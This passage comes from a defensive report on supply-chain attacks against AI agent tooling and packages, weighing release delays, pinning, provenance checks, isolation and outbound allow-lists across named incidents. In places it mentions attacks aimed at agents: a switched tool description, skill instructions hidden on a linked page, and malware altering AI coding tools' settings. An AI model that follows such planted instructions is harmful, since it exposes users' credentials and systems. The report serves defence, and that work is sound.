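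Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds each new version for a few days before releasing it. Debian, a Linux distribution, makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. A queue protects people who have never heard of the setting, and it lets the registry notify maintainers that a release is coming. With a queue, Cline's maintainers would have had days to notice version 2.3.0, which none of them had made.

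A publication queue would make developers wait longer for updates. One of Brockmeier's readers described making a change that has to pass through three or four packages, each depending on the last. With a three-day queue, a change to four packages in turn would take twelve days, unless the registry let people request a queued version by name. Woodruff agrees that queues would be better but doubts that registries can easily take instant publication away from developers who are used to it.

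The other objection is that a delay holds back urgent fixes. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* argues that known vulnerabilities are the more frequent danger, and that a delay can deadlock with the tools that protect against them. For example, a company's vulnerability scanner might reject the old version while its package manager rejects the new one as too recent.

Most tools that delay updates provide a way to exempt security fixes. Dependabot opens security updates immediately. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts its delay when the installed version has a published security warning. These exemptions depend on somebody publishing the warning, but a maintainer may fix a flaw without announcing it. Attackers can then work out the flaw from the change, which language models have made easier. An attacker could also falsely label a malicious release as a security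 fix, but the label would draw attention to it.

The harm from a late fix depends on the system. A public web server may be attacked within hours of a flaw becoming known, so its operators need a quick way to make exceptions to the waiting period for updates. A fix to a library that formats text on an analyst's laptop can usually wait a week.

### Pinning versions and contents

A project that had pinned LiteLLM to a version from before 24 March would not have received the malicious releases, however long they stayed on PyPI. Pinning would also have kept postmark-mcp's users on version 1.0.15. Unlike a release delay, a pin does not expire, so it also works when detection is slow.

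The contents of a numbered version can change. Git tags can be moved to a different commit, as Trivy's were, so components from GitHub need to be pinned to a commit hash. On PyPI, a publisher can add files to an existing release, such as a build for another operating system, and pip may choose the new file. PyPI reduces this risk by allowing such additions only within 14 days of the release. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), Google's guidance on these attacks, cites LiteLLM and Telnyx as examples of files added to existing releases, but in both cases the attackers published new version numbers. A lock file with hashes protects against both added files and new versions.

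Pinning preserves whatever version the user first installed, including malware. ClawHavoc's skills were harmful from their first upload, so pinning would not have stopped that attack. For the fake Paperclip skills, a stored hash would have revealed the change to someone who had installed them by 10 July, but not to someone who installed them on 12 July.

Pinned software also receives no fixes, so its known flaws remain, as they do in the abandoned MCP servers that coding agents still install. Somebody has to update each pin, and a bot that proposes new versions after a delay can do much of that work.

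Pinning cannot cover a remote MCP server because there is no file on the user's machine to hash. Hashing or signing the server's tool definitions does not detect changes to the code that runs the tools. Pinning would not have stopped AIR's skill either, because its harmful instructions were on a web page outside the pinned files.

### AsyncAPI: malicious packages with valid provenance

Trusted publishing and provenance attestations address a different weakness, the theft of publishing tokens. On 14 July 2026, an attacker bypassed both and compromised four npm packages from AsyncAPI, a project that maintains a standard for describing how programs exchange messages. The four packages had more than 3 million weekly downloads in total, according to Datadog's *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026).

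The attack on AsyncAPI began with a pull request, as in the Amazon Q case. The project used a GitHub workflow to build previews of proposed changes to its documentation. The workflow loaded the attacker's code while running with the main repository's privileges, which gave that code access to the project's secrets. The attacker opened dozens of pull requests to hide the one that carried the attack, according to Chainguard's *AsyncAPI supply chain compromise* (2026).

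Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise* (2026) reconstructs the next few hours:

| Time on 14 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:11 | The preview workflow starts processing the attacker's pull request |
| 07:05 | A release workflow starts after an unauthorised change from the project's bot account |
| About 07:10 | The project's own system publishes three malicious packages |
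| 08:06 | It publishes a malicious test version of a fourth package |
| 08:30 | It publishes the same code as that package's stable version |

StepSecurity (2026) reported that all five versions were gone from npm by 11:18, so the longest exposure was about four hours. Microsoft found no record of the theft itself, but the attacker most likely took the bot's token through the preview workflow.

AsyncAPI used trusted publishing, so there was no long-lived npm token to steal. The attacker could publish without one because anyone who could push code as the bot could start the genuine release process, which requested its own temporary credential and published the result. All five versions carried valid attestations that correctly named the repository, the commit and the workflow. Nobody at AsyncAPI had authorised the commit, but the attestations could not show that.

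LiteLLM's October release had the same weakness. An expert quoted by ReversingLabs describes a similar weakness in malicious packages from TanStack, another JavaScript project. Trusted publishing makes a stolen npm token useless, but it also makes control of the source repository more valuable to attackers. According to Stéphane Robert's blog, it also concentrates risk in the few large build services that support it.

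npm version 12, which blocks install scripts by default, had come out six days before the attack. It made no difference, because the malicious code was in files that ran when a program loaded the package. The code fetched a second program that let the attacker control the machine remotely and survive a restart.

Analysts disagree about what that program did next. Microsoft found modules for stealing credentials, spreading to other packages and altering the settings of AI coding tools, but all were switched off in this build. The Japanese firm GMO Flatt Security described the theft and spreading functions as working, according to @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026). Datadog also says the code stole credentials. Affected users had to replace their credentials either way, because the attacker could have switched the modules on remotely.

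Provenance checks are more useful against releases that lack provenance, such as those uploaded with a stolen token. pnpm's optional `trustPolicy: no-downgrade` setting refuses a version with weaker proof of origin than earlier ones. It would have blocked Cline 2.3.0 if Cline's previous releases had carried stronger proof.

Several other measures could have stopped the AsyncAPI attack. A one-day release delay would have lasted longer than the attack. According to GitHub, npm has also offered staged publishing since May 2026, which holds a new version until a person approves it with a two-factor login. A maintainer asked at 07:10 to approve a release nobody had planned would have had good reason to refuse. But projects have to opt in, and a maintainer who approves several releases a day may stop checking them closely.

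Fixing the workflow was the most direct remedy. Someone had demonstrated the weakness on 29 April, and a proposed fix had been awaiting review since 17 May. In June, GitHub changed its standard component for loading code so that it blocks a stranger's code in such privileged workflows. The change may not have reached AsyncAPI's copy by 14 July.

Chainguard, which sells a catalogue of packages it rebuilds itself, says the malicious versions failed its comparison with the source code and never entered the catalogue. This is surprising, because the attacker's changes were in the source repository. Chainguard may have compared the packages with a different branch. It also says a configurable release delay protected its customers, which is more plausible.

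### Limiting what malicious code can reach

The defences described so far try to keep malicious code out. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells managed development environments, recommends measures that also limit the damage if it gets in. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, he advises companies to install from an internal catalogue of approved versions, delete each build environment after use, make credentials expire within an hour, and block connections to unapproved addresses.

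An approved catalogue is a private registry that holds only the package versions a company has accepted. A new release doesn't reach employees until somebody adds it. This would have kept out every hijacked package in the cases above. For the defence to work, each approval must name an exact version, not just a package, and employees' computers must be unable to install from the public registry. Vanderlee and Carrera warn that Python projects that still install directly from PyPI bypass the company's checks.

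The catalogue's main drawback is the labour it requires. In the Corelight test, 23 of one MCP server's 69 packages changed version within five weeks. At ten minutes per change, a reviewer would spend nearly four hours on that server alone, and a company may use dozens. Many companies will instead admit new versions automatically after a waiting period, so the catalogue will only delay new releases across the company.

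Isolation means running a component where it can't reach other files and secrets. It would have kept LiteLLM's publishing token from the Trivy scanner. Deleting a build machine after each job removes malware designed to remain there, such as the program in LiteLLM's October release that checked hourly for new code. However, it doesn't undo a theft during the job. A coding agent also needs access to its project, and each folder or account a user opens to it gives malicious code more to take.

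Narrowing permissions helps most when a component has access it doesn't need, as with the GitHub tokens stolen in the Amazon Q and October LiteLLM attacks. It would not have helped with postmark-mcp, because the line added to it needed only permission to send email.

Short-lived credentials help less when the attacker acts quickly. Vanderlee and Carrera suggest that developers' personal tokens should last at most seven days, and those of automated systems only minutes. An anonymous correspondent claimed to hold Cline's npm token on 10 February 2026, and somebody used one on the 17th. With a seven-day limit, the token would probably have expired by then. TeamPCP released the malicious Trivy on 19 March and the malicious LiteLLM five days later, so a seven-day token might still have worked for the second release, but a one-hour token would not.

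The malware in Microsoft's agent-framework requested new cloud tokens, but StepSecurity found no confirmation that the cloud services granted any. A company that had installed the package still had to review what its build systems were allowed to request, because replacing stored passwords does not cancel a token that a service has already issued.

An allow-list for outbound traffic lets a machine contact only approved addresses. It could have stopped the March LiteLLM malware from sending stolen credentials to its imitation domain. It is also safer than blocking known bad addresses one by one, because the AsyncAPI malware had several fallback channels, including BitTorrent and the Ethereum network. An allow-list would not have detected postmark-mcp, which contacted only Postmark.

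Lists of approved network destinations suit build machines, which contact the same few services every day. An agent that researches questions on the web may need a new site every few minutes, and a person who has to approve each one will soon approve them without checking. When GitHub described its 2026 changes, its network firewall for build machines was still a preview that recorded traffic without blocking it.

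### What registries and agent makers require

Some of these protections are now rules that apply to everyone who uses a registry:

| Registry | Rule | Since |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Publishers must use two-factor login | January 2024 |
| npm | High-impact accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or use of a recovery code | June 2026 |
| npm | Version 12 of its installer runs dependencies' install scripts only if the project allows them | July 2026 |
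| PyPI | Publishers cannot add files to a release more than 14 days old | July 2026 |

None of these rules would have prevented the March attack on LiteLLM, because TeamPCP used a valid token to publish new versions. GitHub's build service made a more relevant change in June 2026, when it stopped less trusted workflows from altering a cache they share with others. Attackers probably used such a cache to get from Cline's triage assistant to its publishing tokens.

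The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, requires publishers to prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. The package itself must also contain the matching name. The developer of postmark-mcp could not have registered it under Postmark's domain, but he could have listed it under his own GitHub name. The registry stores descriptions and links, not the code, and leaves malware scanning to the package registries and to catalogues that build on its data.

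Agent makers review some extensions themselves. Anthropic requires outside plugins to meet quality and security standards before they enter its official directory, but warns users that it cannot verify that a plugin won't change. When OpenAI opened its directory of ChatGPT apps to submissions in December 2025, its rules fixed the names and descriptions of an app's tools at publication, and developers had to resubmit the app to change them. That rule would have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, which switched a tool's description, but not an attack that changed the program and left the description the same.

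### What public bodies ask

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, published a list of the ten main risks for AI agents in December 2025. Its fourth entry covers supply-chain weaknesses in tools, plugins, prompts and other agents. In this voluntary guidance, OWASP advises developers to verify where components come from, pin them by content hash, isolate them, and prepare a way to shut off a compromised one quickly.

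In September 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about a worm spreading through npm. In non-binding advice, CISA told organisations to check their dependencies, pin them to versions from before the outbreak, replace developers' credentials and block connections to webhook.site, which the worm had used to receive data. Fourteen months later, the malware in Microsoft's agent-framework sent stolen data to the same service, so an organisation that still blocked the site would have stopped that transmission.

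The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding on companies that make, import or distribute software and connected devices for the EU market, wherever they are based. It exempts volunteers who publish open-source code without a commercial purpose and places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
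| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties apply, including checks on third-party components |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An incident counts as severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product. This duty had begun before the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, so a manufacturer covered by the Act would have had to report an attack like it.

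From December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers, including companies that sell agents, to take care that components from others, including open-source ones, do not weaken their products. They will have to keep a list of components that covers at least the top-level dependencies. A list limited to those dependencies could omit LiteLLM if another library had installed it, which is how LiteLLM reached the user who discovered the March attack.

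### The defences compared

The table shows whether each defence would have stopped each attack if the user had put it in place beforehand. The pinning column also applies to an internal catalogue that approves exact versions.

| Case | Seven-day release delay | Pinning to an earlier copy | Provenance check | Isolation | Outbound allow-list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | For the first seven days | Yes | Only if it required Postmark's own repository | No | No |
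| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | Yes, for automatic updates | Yes | No | Would have limited damage | No |
| Cline 2.3.0 | Yes | Yes | Only if earlier versions had stronger proof | Would have limited damage | Only if it blocked the public npm registry |
| LiteLLM, March | Yes | Yes | Unlikely, as trusted publishing came later | Partly, as a gateway needs its keys | Yes, against sending stolen data |
| LiteLLM, October | Yes, on PyPI | Yes | No | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, against sending stolen data |
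| AsyncAPI | Yes | Yes | No | Would have limited damage | Yes, against remote control |
| Invariant Labs' server | No | Only with a hash of the tool definitions | No | No | No |
| ClawHavoc | For many skills, if agents had such a setting | No, harmful from the start | No | Only if the agent ran the malware, not the user | Partly |
| AIR's skill | No | No | No | Would have limited damage | Yes, if the linked site was not approved |
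| Fake Paperclip skills | No | Yes, for copies from before 11 July | No | Would have limited damage | Yes |
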